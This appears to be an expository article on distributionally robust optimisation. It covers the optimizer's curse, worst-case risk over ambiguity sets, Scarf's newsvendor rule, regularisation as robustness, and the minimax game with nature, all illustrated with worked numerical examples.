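# Worst-case risk and worst-case optimal risk in distributionally robust decision-making

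## Risk, nominal risk and the optimizer's curse

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of making decisions when nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes. The decision-maker specifies an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions that might govern the outcomes, and judges each available decision by its worst-case risk, which is its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set. The worst-case optimal risk is the lowest worst-case risk among the available decisions.

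Distributionally robust optimization grew out of stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955. A stochastic program looks for the decision with the lowest expected loss under a single known distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report that credit for the robust version usually goes to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many papers a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They give two reasons for abandoning the single distribution. First, an expected loss can be very hard to calculate when many quantities are uncertain at once. Second, the distribution is in practice an estimate, and a decision picked for its low estimated loss tends to have a higher loss than estimated, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

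### Loss, risk and optimal risk

A decision is one of the available options, such as an order quantity or a portfolio. The outcome is what the decision-maker cannot know when choosing, such as demand or next year's returns. The loss is a number that measures how badly the decision turns out once the outcome is known, and a gain counts as a negative loss. A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability, and the expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by those probabilities.

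The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds, and the infimum is the largest number that none of them falls below. They equal the maximum and the minimum when those exist, but a set can have an infimum without having a minimum. For example, if the available decisions have expected losses of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on without end, the infimum is 0, although no decision has an expected loss of 0.

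Write P for a distribution, d for a decision, Z for the uncertain outcome and ℓ(d, Z) for the loss. The risk of the decision under P is its expected loss,

R(P, d) = E_P[ℓ(d, Z)],

and the optimal risk under P is the infimum of that quantity over the available decisions,

R*(P) = inf_d R(P, d).

Apart from notation, these definitions are the ones in the tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019). A decision's risk is defined with respect to a distribution. The true distribution is the one that governs the outcomes, and the risk under it is the risk that ultimately matters.

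Economists and bankers use the word "risk" differently from the definition above. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, kept it for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes, from calculation or past experience. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they don't, usually because the case is too unusual to group with others, and many later writers call this "ambiguity". Under the definition above, risk is a number that a decision has whether or not anybody can work it out. Someone who takes a decision with a risk of 4.5, but has no idea of that figure, faces uncertainty in Knight's sense. A small sample puts the decision-maker between Knight's two cases, because ten observations make some distributions implausible without singling one out.

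In finance, a risk measure is an amount of capital, which Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe as the money that an institution must add to a position to make it acceptable. The most common risk measure in practice, Value at Risk, is the smallest amount that keeps the probability of a shortfall at or below a chosen level. Suppose a position loses 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is 3, but its Value at Risk is 10 at a level of 5% and zero at a level of 40%, so Value at Risk can differ greatly from expected loss. However, Föllmer and Weber explain that an important class of risk measures, the coherent ones, can be written as the highest expected loss over some set of distributions, which is the form of a worst-case risk.

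### An example with two outcomes

Suppose the outcome is either 0 or 1, and let q be the probability of 1. Decision A loses 10 if the outcome is 1 and nothing otherwise. Decision B loses 4 whatever happens. For example, outcome 1 could be a machine breaking down, where A is leaving it uninsured and B is paying a premium of 4 for full cover.

The risk of A is 10q and the risk of B is 4, so the two are equal at q = 0.4. A is the better decision when q is below 0.4, and B is better when q is above it. The optimal risk is the smaller of 10q and 4.

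The decision-maker does not know q, but three of ten past observations are 1s, so the obvious estimate of q is 0.3. A single distribution used in place of the true one is called the nominal distribution, and the risk of a decision under it is the nominal risk. Decision A has a nominal risk of 3 and decision B has a nominal risk of 4, so a decision-maker who minimises nominal risk picks A and expects an average loss of 3.

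If the true q is 0.45, the risk of A is 4.5, which is 50% over the budget and higher than B's risk of 4. The sample need not have looked unusual, because about 27% of samples of ten contain three or fewer 1s when q is 0.45.

Minimising nominal risk is standard practice in several fields. The nominal distribution is usually the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observations a probability of 1/N, so the nominal risk of a decision is its average loss over the sample. In stochastic programming this is called sample average approximation. *The Impact of Sampling Methods on Bias and Variance* (2012) describes it as drawing a limited number of random scenarios and solving the problem on those alone. In machine learning it is called empirical risk minimisation, where the decision is a model and the analyst chooses the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. Analysts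 who know something about the shape of the distribution can instead fit a standard family, such as the normal, by estimating its mean and covariance. Both approaches treat an estimated distribution as if it were the true one.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

For any fixed decision, the errors from lucky and unlucky samples cancel on average, but they no longer cancel once the decision-maker chooses by comparing the estimates. An unlucky sample therefore does not fully explain the bad result in the example.

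Write P̂ for the nominal distribution, and suppose that it is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true distribution P on average over all the samples that might have turned up. The empirical distribution has this property. Because an expected loss is a weighted sum of losses, with the probabilities as weights, averaging the probabilities also averages the risk. So for any decision d fixed in advance,

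E[R(P̂, d)] = R(P, d),

where E stands for the average over samples. In the example, the fraction of 1s in a sample averages q, so the nominal risk of A averages 10q. Nobody who always chose A would have grounds for complaint.

Now let the choice depend on the sample. In every sample, the lowest nominal risk on offer is no higher than the nominal risk of any particular decision d. Averaging over samples preserves the inequality, so the average of the lowest nominal risk is at most R(P, d). This holds for each d, including the decision that is truly best, and therefore

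E[inf_d R(P̂, d)] ≤ inf_d R(P, d) = R*(P).

The expected minimum is at most the minimum of the expectations. The inequality is strict if estimation errors sometimes make another decision look better than the truly best one.

The actual cost lies on the other side of R*(P). Let d̂ be the decision that minimises nominal risk. Its risk under the true distribution, the out-of-sample risk, cannot be lower than the optimal risk, because no decision's risk is. Putting the pieces together gives

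E[R(P̂, d̂)] ≤ R*(P) ≤ E[R(P, d̂)].

Before acting, the decision-maker sees the nominal, or in-sample, risk of the chosen decision d̂. On average, this is lower than the best achievable risk, while the true risk of d̂ is at least as high as the best achievable risk. The difference R(P, d̂) − R(P̂, d̂) is the post-decision disappointment, and the optimizer's curse is that this difference is positive on average. The argument, which follows Kuhn and colleagues, does not depend on assumptions about the shape of the error distribution or how the errors for different decisions are related.

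The disappointment has two parts, as *The Optimizer's Windfall* (2026) notes for the mirror-image problem of choosing a maximum. One is the bias in the optimal value, the gap between the average figure seen beforehand and R*(P). The other is regret, the amount by which the chosen decision falls short of the best one. The two-outcome example shows both. Let the true q be 0.45 and average over all possible samples of ten, with ties going to B. The decision-maker sees a nominal risk of 3.61 on average. The optimal risk is 4, and the decisions actually taken have an average risk of 4.13. Of the total disappointment of 0.52, then, 0.39 is bias in the optimal value and 0.13 is regret, which comes from the 27% of samples that lead to A. (If the true q is exactly 0.4, A and B are equally good and regret is impossible. The average nominal risk is then 3.40 against an actual 4.)

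Bias in the optimal value and regret need different remedies. Bias leads the decision-maker to budget the wrong amount, though the decision itself may be perfectly good. Regret is a real loss that a better decision would have avoided. An unbiased forecast therefore corrects the budget but does not reduce the regret.

All of this holds on average, but in a particular case the true risk can be lower than the nominal risk. For example, if the sample contains three 1s while the true q is 0.2, decision A has a nominal risk of 3 and a true risk of 2.

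### How large the effect is

The optimizer's curse grows with the number of decisions compared. Suppose ten decisions all have a true risk of 5, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of ten independent standard normal draws averages about −1.54, so the decision with the lowest estimate appears, on average, to have a risk of about 3.46. This understates its true risk by nearly a third, even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

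James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They wrote about decision analysis, where an analyst recommends the option with the highest estimated value, whereas here the chosen decision has the lowest estimated loss. Their opening examples, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, have the same design as the case of the ten decisions. With equal true values and independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, with each further option adding less than the one before.

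Equal true values are the worst case in this family, because then even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. Smith and Winkler also looked at three options whose true values lie a fixed distance apart. As that distance grows, the analyst picks the best option more often and the expected disappointment shrinks. The figures first published for this case were considerably too low because of a simulation error, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007) replaced them. At a separation of one standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21 instead of 0.05, even though the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time.

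Positive correlation between the errors reduces the average disappointment, and negative correlation increases it. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, two options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the analyst picks an option with such an estimate. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero. Estimates that share an input, such as a forecast of the oil in a field that is used in every plan for developing it, therefore lead to less disappointment than the independent case suggests, because a shared error shifts all the estimates together and does not make one option look better than another.

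### The same effect in other fields

Investors met the problem early. Mean-variance optimisation, the standard method of portfolio choice, uses estimates of each security's expected return and of how the returns vary together to compute the portfolio with the best trade-off between return and variance. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's main defect is that it tends to maximise the effect of errors in those estimates. If the analyst overestimates a security's return, the security looks better than it is and gets a large share of the portfolio. Michaud found that the result can be worse than putting the same amount into every security, though he still thought the method better than many ad hoc alternatives. *Computing Efficient Frontiers*, a later study of estimation error in the same model, adds that the errors grow with the number of securities,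 as Smith and Winkler's examples would suggest.

In machine learning, this effect is called overfitting. A flexible model class contains some models that happen to fit chance features of the training data, and empirical risk minimisation selects them, so the selected model's training loss understates its loss on new data. Auction theorists call the effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who wins an object of uncertain value is likely to have overestimated it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the winner's curse, post-decision surprise and the optimizer's curse as one phenomenon, a case of regression to the mean.

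The optimizer's curse has been known for a long time, but researchers still often fail to guard against it. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that report how much a data-driven policy improves on existing practice. All but two used a method that is open to the curse. They fitted a predictive model, used it to choose the policy, and then relied on model predictions again to evaluate that policy. Bastani and colleagues tested this method by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities to raise employment, in a setting where no assignment rule could beat a random one. The method still reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The real programmes may still work, but the original estimates could not establish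 that, and one of the research teams has since used a sounder method to establish that there are gains.

Bastani and colleagues also examine sample splitting, a popular remedy in which the analyst chooses the decision on one part of the data and evaluates it on the rest. This leaves fewer observations for choosing, but in the two-outcome example it gives an unbiased estimate, because one can calculate what A or B would have cost under any past outcome. In the refugee problem, nobody observes how a family would have fared in a city it did not go to, so the analyst must estimate that outcome with a second model, which can share the first one's systematic errors. Bastani and colleagues construct cases in which the false gain is arbitrarily large despite a split sample and an accurate model. The derivation above assumed unbiased estimates, so it describes a milder form of the optimizer's curse.

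### What a better estimate can and cannot do

More data reduce the expected disappointment. In the two-outcome example with a true q of 0.4, it averages 0.60 with ten observations, 0.19 with a hundred and 0.06 with a thousand, so a tenfold increase in the sample cuts it to about a third. Mak, Morton and Wood proved in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (1999) that, in general, the expected optimum of the sampled problem lies below the true optimum and rises monotonically toward it as the sample grows. The gap closes only in the limit, because the expected minimum of unbiased estimates stays strictly below the minimum of their expectations as long as errors can change which decision comes out ahead. Adding more decisions to choose from increases the disappointment. With a hundred equally good decisions instead of ten, it rises from 1.54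 to about 2.51 standard deviations, and reversing that increase takes about 2.7 times as much data.

If more data are not to be had, one might look for a cleverer way of using the sample. There is little room for one. The fraction of 1s is already the most precise unbiased estimate of q that any statistical technique can extract from ten independent observations, and at q = 0.3 it has a standard deviation of 0.145, which amounts to 1.45 in the risk of A. Kuhn and colleagues give general versions of this limit. When the shape of the distribution is known and only its parameters are missing, a classical result, the Cramér–Rao inequality, sets a floor under the variance of any unbiased estimate of them. When nothing is known about the shape, they measure error by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn the estimate into the truth.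 For outcomes spread over m dimensions, no distribution concentrated on N points can approach the truth faster than in proportion to N^(−1/m), and the empirical distribution already attains that rate. With ten uncertain quantities, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many observations. (That is a statement about the whole distribution. The estimated risk of one fixed decision normally improves much faster, with the square root of N.)

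Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. The analyst uses Bayes' rule to combine the estimates with a prior distribution for the options' true values, and chooses by the resulting averages, which pull extreme estimates towards the prior mean. If there are again ten decisions, but their true risks are normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as that of the estimation errors, the lowest raw estimate averages 2.82, while the true risk of the corresponding decision averages 3.91. The Bayesian estimate is halfway between the raw estimate and 5, so it also averages 3.91, and the average disappointment is zero.

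The correction works because the prior was correct. Ben-Haim asks where such a prior is supposed to come from, which is hard to answer for an analyst who started without knowing the distribution of the outcomes. If the analyst applies the same correction when all ten true risks are 5, the corrected figure averages 4.23, so half the curse remains. Information from outside the sample removed the other half, and it helped only to the extent that it was true.

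Kuhn and colleagues conclude that once the estimate is as good as the data allow, only the decision problem can still be changed. They keep the nominal distribution but no longer treat it as the true one, and they evaluate each decision under every distribution within a chosen distance of it.

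## The worst-case optimal risk and how its decisions differ from nominal ones

Write U for the ambiguity set and Q for a distribution in it. The worst-case risk of decision d is

W(U, d) = sup_{Q in U} R(Q, d),

and the worst-case optimal risk is the infimum of that quantity over the available decisions,

W*(U) = inf_d W(U, d).

Kuhn and colleagues define both quantities this way for ambiguity sets that are balls, which contain every distribution within a chosen distance (the radius) of a nominal distribution, but the same definitions work for any set of distributions. A robust decision attains the infimum, and a nominal decision minimises nominal risk. Because the supremum is inside the infimum, each decision is evaluated under its own worst distribution, which may be quite different from another decision's.

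In the two-outcome example, suppose that the decision-maker treats every q from 0.1 to 0.5 as possible. A then has a worst-case risk of 5, reached at q = 0.5, and B, which always loses 4, has a worst-case risk of 4. The worst-case optimal risk is therefore 4, and B attains it. The nominal rule looks only at q = 0.3, where A has a risk of 3, and takes A. If the true q is 0.3, the robust decision-maker pays 1 more than necessary, and if it is 0.5, the robust decision-maker saves 1. (Ranking the two decisions by their largest regret, a rival criterion, would favour A.)

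The worst-case optimal risk can differ from the nominal optimal risk even when the robust and nominal decisions are the same. If full cover cost 6 instead of 4, the robust decision would be A, as the nominal decision already is. The worst-case optimal risk would then be 5 and the nominal optimal risk 3, which would lead to different budgets. Neither figure is a forecast of A's actual cost, which depends on the true q.

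Several decisions can also share the lowest worst-case risk without being equally good. Suppose the insurer adds a partial policy, C, under which the owner loses 3 in total if the machine keeps running and 5 if it breaks down. The risk of C is 3 + 2q, which reaches 4 at q = 0.5. B and C then have the same worst-case risk, and the worst-case optimal risk is still 4, but C has a lower risk than B at every q below 0.5. Someone who looks only at worst-case risk has no reason to choose C over B and needs a tie-breaker such as the nominal risk, which is 3.6 for C and 4 for B.

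### How the figure changes with the ambiguity set

The worst-case optimal risk never falls when the ambiguity set grows. Adding distributions to the set cannot lower the worst-case risk of any decision, because the supremum then runs over more candidates. If no decision's worst-case risk falls, the lowest of them does not fall either. So if V contains every distribution in U,

W*(U) ≤ W*(V).

When the set contains only the nominal distribution P̂, the worst-case optimal risk equals the nominal optimal risk R*(P̂). Any larger set that still contains P̂ must therefore have a worst-case optimal risk of at least R*(P̂). There is an upper limit too, since the best worst-case risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk of the nominal decision d̂:

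R*(P̂) ≤ W*(U) ≤ W(U, d̂).

In the example, these figures are 3, 4 and 5. The lower limit does not rely on any special property of the nominal distribution, so the worst-case optimal risk is also at least the optimal risk under every other distribution in the set.

The lower limit can fail if the set leaves out the nominal distribution. Suppose the manufacturer's records convince the owner that q lies between 0.05 and 0.2, even though the sample gives 0.3. The worst-case risk of A and the worst-case optimal risk are then both 2, which is lower than the nominal figure of 3.

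*Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) describes the two extremes for the set of distributions. With a single distribution in the set, the problem is an ordinary stochastic program. It becomes robust optimisation, an older method that judges a decision by its single worst outcome, when the set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, because one of those distributions puts all the probability on the worst outcome. In the example, this larger set would give A a worst-case risk of 10 and B a worst-case risk of 4.

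Between the extremes, the size of the set affects the worst-case optimal risk and the robust decision differently. Suppose the set contains every q within r of 0.3. The worst-case risk of A is 3 + 10r as long as r is at most 0.7, and that of B is 4. As r rises from 0 to 0.1, the worst-case optimal risk rises from 3 to 4, while A remains the robust decision. Above 0.1, the robust decision is B, and enlarging the set further changes neither the decision nor the worst-case optimal risk. An owner who is unsure whether r should be 0.2 or 0.4 therefore doesn't need to choose between them, but the choice between 0.05 and 0.15 matters because it changes whether the robust decision is to insure.

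### Scarf's inventory problem

With only two decisions, the robust rule either switches the decision or leaves it unchanged. Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) studies a problem with a continuous range of decisions and a one-line solution. A newsvendor orders x units before learning the demand D, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution of D with mean m and standard deviation s.

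Scarf maximised the worst-case expected profit. The version here minimises a cost instead, as do Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Verseveldt (2024), in *Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand*. Each unsold unit costs h and each unit of unmet demand costs b. Write (z)⁺ for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise. The loss is h(x − D)⁺ + b(D − x)⁺. Since (x − D)⁺ = x − D + (D − x)⁺, the risk is

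h(x − m) + (b + h) E[(D − x)⁺].

Only the expected shortage, E[(D − x)⁺], depends on the shape of the distribution, so the worst case is the distribution that makes it as large as possible. One can picture an adversary, called nature, who picks that distribution from the ambiguity set. The shortage equals half the sum of |D − x| and D − x. The average of D − x is m − x. The average of |D − x| is at most the square root of the average of (D − x)², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the average of (D − x)² is s² + (x − m)². Therefore

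E[(D − x)⁺] ≤ ½ [√(s² + (x − m)²) − (x − m)].

The two sides are equal when |D − x| always has the same value, which happens when demand takes just two values, one as far above the order as the other is below it. For every x there is exactly one such distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Nature can therefore reach the bound, and the worst-case risk of ordering x is

W(x) = ½(b + h) √(s² + (x − m)²) − ½(b − h)(x − m).

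This is a convex function of x. Its derivative is zero where (x − m)/√(s² + (x − m)²) = (b − h)/(b + h), which gives the robust order

x* = m + s(b − h) / (2√(bh)).

Putting x* back into W gives the worst-case optimal risk,

W* = s√(bh).

Gallego and Moon (1993) gave a very compact proof of Scarf's rule in *The Distribution Free Newsboy Problem* and extended the rule to cases such as random yields and a second chance to buy. When several products share a budget, the buyer can apply the same bound to each product and minimise the sum of the bounds, as *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) explains.

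With m = 100, s = 20, h = 1 and b = 4, the robust order is 100 + 20 × 3/4 = 115, and the worst-case optimal risk is 20 × 2 = 40. The worst-case distribution for this order, meaning the one that gives it the highest risk, has demand of 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. If demand is 90, the newsvendor has 25 unsold units, which cost 25. If demand is 140, the newsvendor is 25 units short, which costs 100. The average cost is therefore 40. Under this distribution, every order between 90 and 140 has the same average cost, so the newsvendor gains nothing by moving away from 115, and the order and the distribution form a saddle point, a pair from which neither side gains by moving alone.

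W* does not depend on mean demand, because the cost depends only on the difference between the order and demand. A newsvendor with a mean demand of 1,000 and the same standard deviation would order 1,015 and face the same worst-case risk of 40.

Scarf also required demand to be non-negative. This makes no difference in the example, because the worst-case distribution has no negative demand. It matters when demand varies a lot and the profit margin is thin. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) give the full solution in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*. It depends on the critical ratio, b/(b + h), which in the profit version is a unit's profit margin as a share of its price. If the ratio is below s²/(m² + s²), the robust newsvendor orders nothing.

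Suppose a unit costs 6 and sells for 10, and demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100. The critical ratio is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, so the robust order is zero. This result comes from a two-point distribution in which demand is 0 or 200 with equal probability. Each unit ordered, up to 200, then sells half the time and brings in 5 on average, less than its cost of 6. A nominal newsvendor who fits an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation orders 51 units and expects a profit of about 93. Under the two-point distribution, that order loses about 51 on average.

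The robust order can also change sharply near the threshold. The robust newsvendor orders nothing if the selling price is slightly below 12 and about 100 if it is slightly above, while the exponential model gives an order of about 69 in both cases. The worst-case expected profit does not jump, because at a price of exactly 12 every order from 0 to 100 has a worst-case expected profit of zero. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) finds a similar pattern for a newsvendor who gives bad outcomes more weight than an expected value does. That newsvendor orders nothing when demand varies enough relative to its mean, and orders the mean adjusted by a multiple of the standard deviation when demand varies little.

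### How far apart the two orders can be

In the earlier example, demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and Scarf's newsvendor orders 115 when b = 4. A nominal newsvendor instead assumes that demand is normally distributed. When the distribution is known, the best order is the level that demand stays below with a probability equal to the critical ratio. That probability is 0.8 here, so the nominal order is about 116.8. If the normal model is right, choosing the robust order raises the expected cost only slightly, from about 28.0 to about 28.1. It also lowers the worst-case risk only slightly, from 40.1 to 40.

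The agreement breaks down as shortages become more expensive. In the table, h is always 1 and the nominal distribution is normal.

| Shortage cost b | Robust order | Nominal order | Worst-case risk, robust order | Worst-case risk, nominal order | Nominal risk, robust order | Nominal risk, nominal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 115 | 116.8 | 40.0 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 28.0 |
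| 19 | 141.3 | 132.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 44.1 | 41.3 |
| 99 | 198.5 | 146.5 | 199.0 | 252.4 | 98.5 | 53.3 |

At b = 1 the two newsvendors order the same quantity and differ only in their estimates of what it may cost. At b = 99 the robust newsvendor orders 52 units more, which lowers the worst-case risk by about a fifth but nearly doubles the cost if demand is normal. Whether that is a good trade depends on how plausible the worst case is. The worst-case distribution for the order of 198.5 gives demand of 98 with probability 0.99 and 299 with probability 0.01. The higher figure is almost ten standard deviations above the mean, where the normal model puts practically no probability, but knowing only the mean and standard deviation of demand does not rule it out.

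A robust order can be smaller than the nominal one. Scarf's rule gives a slightly smaller order than the normal model when a shortage costs more than an unsold unit but less than about seven times as much, as at b = 4. The rule guards against both ordering too much and ordering too little, and the costs determine whether it raises or lowers the order.

Das and colleagues explain why the gap between Scarf's order and the nominal one widens at high critical ratios. Whatever the costs, Scarf's order is exactly what a newsvendor would choose if they believed that demand followed a heavy-tailed distribution, namely a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom and the low values replaced by zero. That distribution has infinite variance, so it isn't in the ambiguity set. When the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 20 in Scarf's problem, its 80th percentile is 115, close to that of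 the normal distribution, but its 99th percentile is 198.5. Scarf had already compared his rule with a normal approximation to Poisson demand and found the orders very close for critical ratios between 5% and 95%. Above that range, his rule gave larger orders.

The choice of ambiguity set matters as much as the decision to be robust. Suppose the newsvendor knows the average absolute distance of demand from its mean, about 16 for the normal model above, instead of the standard deviation. The robust order is then exactly 100, however expensive shortages are. The ambiguity set now includes distributions that put a tiny probability on an enormous demand, so ordering more than the mean never reduces the worst-case expected shortage and only adds unsold stock. At b = 99 the worst-case optimal risk is about 798, four times Scarf's figure, yet the order is far smaller than both orders in the table.

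Kleer and colleagues studied the cases in between by varying the power to which they raise deviations from the mean, where a lower power allows heavier tails. With b = 10 and h = 1, lowering the power always raised the worst-case optimal cost. As the power fell, the order rose until the power reached about 2.5, then fell back towards the mean. So as the set expands, the worst-case optimal risk moves in one direction, but the decision may change direction.

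### Robustness as a penalty on sensitivity

For some ambiguity sets, one can write the worst-case risk as the nominal risk plus a penalty, which shows directly which decisions the robust rule will avoid. Take a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius ε, which lets nature move the nominal distribution's probability over an average distance of at most ε. The Lipschitz constant L(d) of a decision's loss is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the outcome. Moving all the probability by an average distance of ε can raise the expected loss by at most ε times that rate, so, as Kuhn and colleagues show,

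W(U, d) ≤ R(P̂, d) + ε L(d).

In the two-outcome example, changing the estimate from 0.3 to q moves |q − 0.3| of probability a distance of 1, from one outcome to the other, so the range from 0.1 to 0.5 is a ball of radius 0.2. A's loss differs by 10 between the outcomes, so its penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Adding this to its nominal risk of 3 gives its worst-case risk of 5. B's loss is the same in both outcomes, so its penalty is zero. A's nominal risk is 1 lower than B's, but at this radius its penalty is larger than that advantage, so B has the lower worst-case risk.

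The bound is not always exact. At a radius of 0.8, the bound for A is 11, although A can never lose more than 10. The nominal distribution puts only 0.7 of its probability on outcome 0, so there is not enough probability to move to use the full radius.

In machine learning, the bound is exact for an important class of models. A linear predictor multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the loss is a convex function of the prediction error with a limited slope, such as the absolute error, that the inputs can take any value, and that nature can change the inputs but not the quantity to be predicted. If nature shifts the inputs by one unit of distance in the worst direction, the prediction changes by the norm of the weights, which is a measure of their overall size. The worst-case risk is then

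average training loss + ε × (steepest slope of the loss) × (norm of the weights).

Nature can reach this figure, or come arbitrarily close to it, by moving a very small amount of probability a very long way. Moving a share ε/M of the probability over a distance M stays within the radius. A convex loss approaches its steepest slope far out in some direction, so when M is large, each unit of distance in that direction increases the loss by almost that slope.

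Suppose one model has weights of 4 and −3 and an average absolute error of 2.0 on the training data, while another has weights of 1 and 0 and an average error of 2.3. With Euclidean distance, the norms of the weights are 5 and 1. At a radius of 0.1, adding a penalty of 0.1 times the norm to each error gives worst-case risks of 2.5 and 2.4, so the robust rule picks the second model, even though it fits the training data less well. The choice of distance determines the norm. If the distance between two sets of inputs is the largest change in any single input, the norm becomes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 7 for the first model and 1 for the second.

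Statisticians added such penalties to the training loss to reduce overfitting, a practice they call regularisation, long before anyone derived them from an ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues note in their survey that many popular penalties can be interpreted this way, and that this helps to explain why they work well in practice. In the example, an analyst who picks a penalty strength of 0.1 is choosing a radius of 0.1, perhaps without realising it. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound to other ways of measuring how far probability is moved. The penalties then also involve the higher derivatives of the loss, which measure how quickly its slope changes.

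### When robustness changes nothing

A penalty affects the choice only if it differs between decisions. In the newsvendor's problem with a Wasserstein ball, the penalty is the same for every order if the nominal distribution is the normal model, demand has no upper limit, and b is at least as large as h. One more unit of demand then changes the loss by at most b, whatever the order, and by exactly b once demand exceeds the order. The adversary can therefore raise the risk of every order by εb, or arbitrarily close to it, where ε is the radius of the ball. The best order is the same as without the adversary for every radius, 116.8 at b = 4 and 146.5 at b = 99. Only the optimal risk rises, for instance from 28.0 to 36.0 at b = 4 and a radius of 2. With Scarf's ambiguity set, the same newsvendor would order 198.5 at b = 99.

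Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a less obvious case. They studied classifiers, which assign each example to a category, and used the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. A classifier's risk is therefore its error rate. Their ambiguity set is a ball in an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that compare how much probability two distributions give to each example. Distributions in this ball can only make existing examples more or less common, within a limit on the total reweighting, and cannot include new ones.

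The worst-case distribution gives more weight to the examples that the classifier gets wrong. These examples all have the same loss, so spreading the extra weight evenly over them raises the error rate by a given amount with the least divergence. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the nominal error, which is the probability of a mistake before reweighting. Hu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error strictly increases with the nominal error until it reaches 1. When the worst-case error is below 1, the classifier with the lowest nominal error also has the lowest worst-case error.

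For one common choice, the Pearson divergence, the function is easy to write down. If the nominal error is e and the size of the ball is δ, the worst-case error is

e + √(δ e(1 − e)),

as long as e is below 1/(1 + δ), and 1 from there on. With δ = 0.5, a classifier that gets 10% of the examples wrong has a worst-case error of about 31%, and one that gets 12% wrong has a worst-case error of about 35%. The decision-maker learns that the error could triple, but picks the same classifier as before. Once the nominal error reaches two thirds, nature can put all the probability on mistakes, and the robust rule can no longer tell such classifiers apart.

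In practice, analysts train classifiers with a smoother loss because the zero-one loss is hard to minimise. The equivalence does not hold exactly for smoother losses, but Hu and colleagues show that the robust method then amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss. This gives more weight to badly misclassified examples, including mislabelled ones, without making the classifier robust in terms of the error rate. In their experiments, the robust method usually had a higher test error than ordinary training.

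They attribute the problem to nature being able to reweight every example separately, and propose that the analyst group the examples and let nature change only the sizes of the groups. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One classifier misclassifies 2% of the first group and 18% of the second, for an average error of 10%, and another misclassifies 12% of both. With the same divergence and δ = 0.5, nature can raise the share of the second group from 50% to about 85%. The uneven classifier then has a worst-case error of 15.7%, while the even one stays at 12% and is the robust choice. With individual reweighting, the uneven classifier would have been chosen, because its worst-case error would be 31%, compared with 35% for the even one.

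## The zero-sum game between the decision-maker and nature

The definition of the worst-case optimal risk has the supremum over distributions inside the infimum over decisions, and it can be read as a zero-sum game. The decision-maker picks a decision d. Nature, an imagined adversary, sees d and picks a distribution Q from the ambiguity set U. The decision-maker then loses R(Q, d), and nature gains the same amount. If both play optimally, this amount is the worst-case optimal risk W*(U).

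In the two-outcome example, nature can collect 5 from A but only 4 from B, so a decision-maker who foresees this picks B.

Nature picks the distribution, not the outcome. It can set the probability of a breakdown as high as 0.5, but whether the machine breaks down is still random. An adversary who could pick the outcome, as in robust optimisation, would cause a loss of 10 under A. The game is a way of calculating and does not establish whether it is sensible to plan as if the world were hostile.

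Kuhn and colleagues call the search for the worst distribution against one fixed decision "nature's subproblem". An expected loss is a sum of losses weighted by their probabilities, so nature maximises a linear function of the distribution in this subproblem.

### From parlour games to statistics

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"), proved the first minimax theorem. It concerns two players who each have finitely many options, and a table that gives the payment from one to the other for every pair of options. Each player may choose probabilities for the options instead of a single option. The theorem states that there is a number v such that the payer can keep the average payment at or below v and the receiver can keep it at or above v, even if the opponent knows the probabilities in advance. It therefore makes no difference which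 player reveals their probabilities first.

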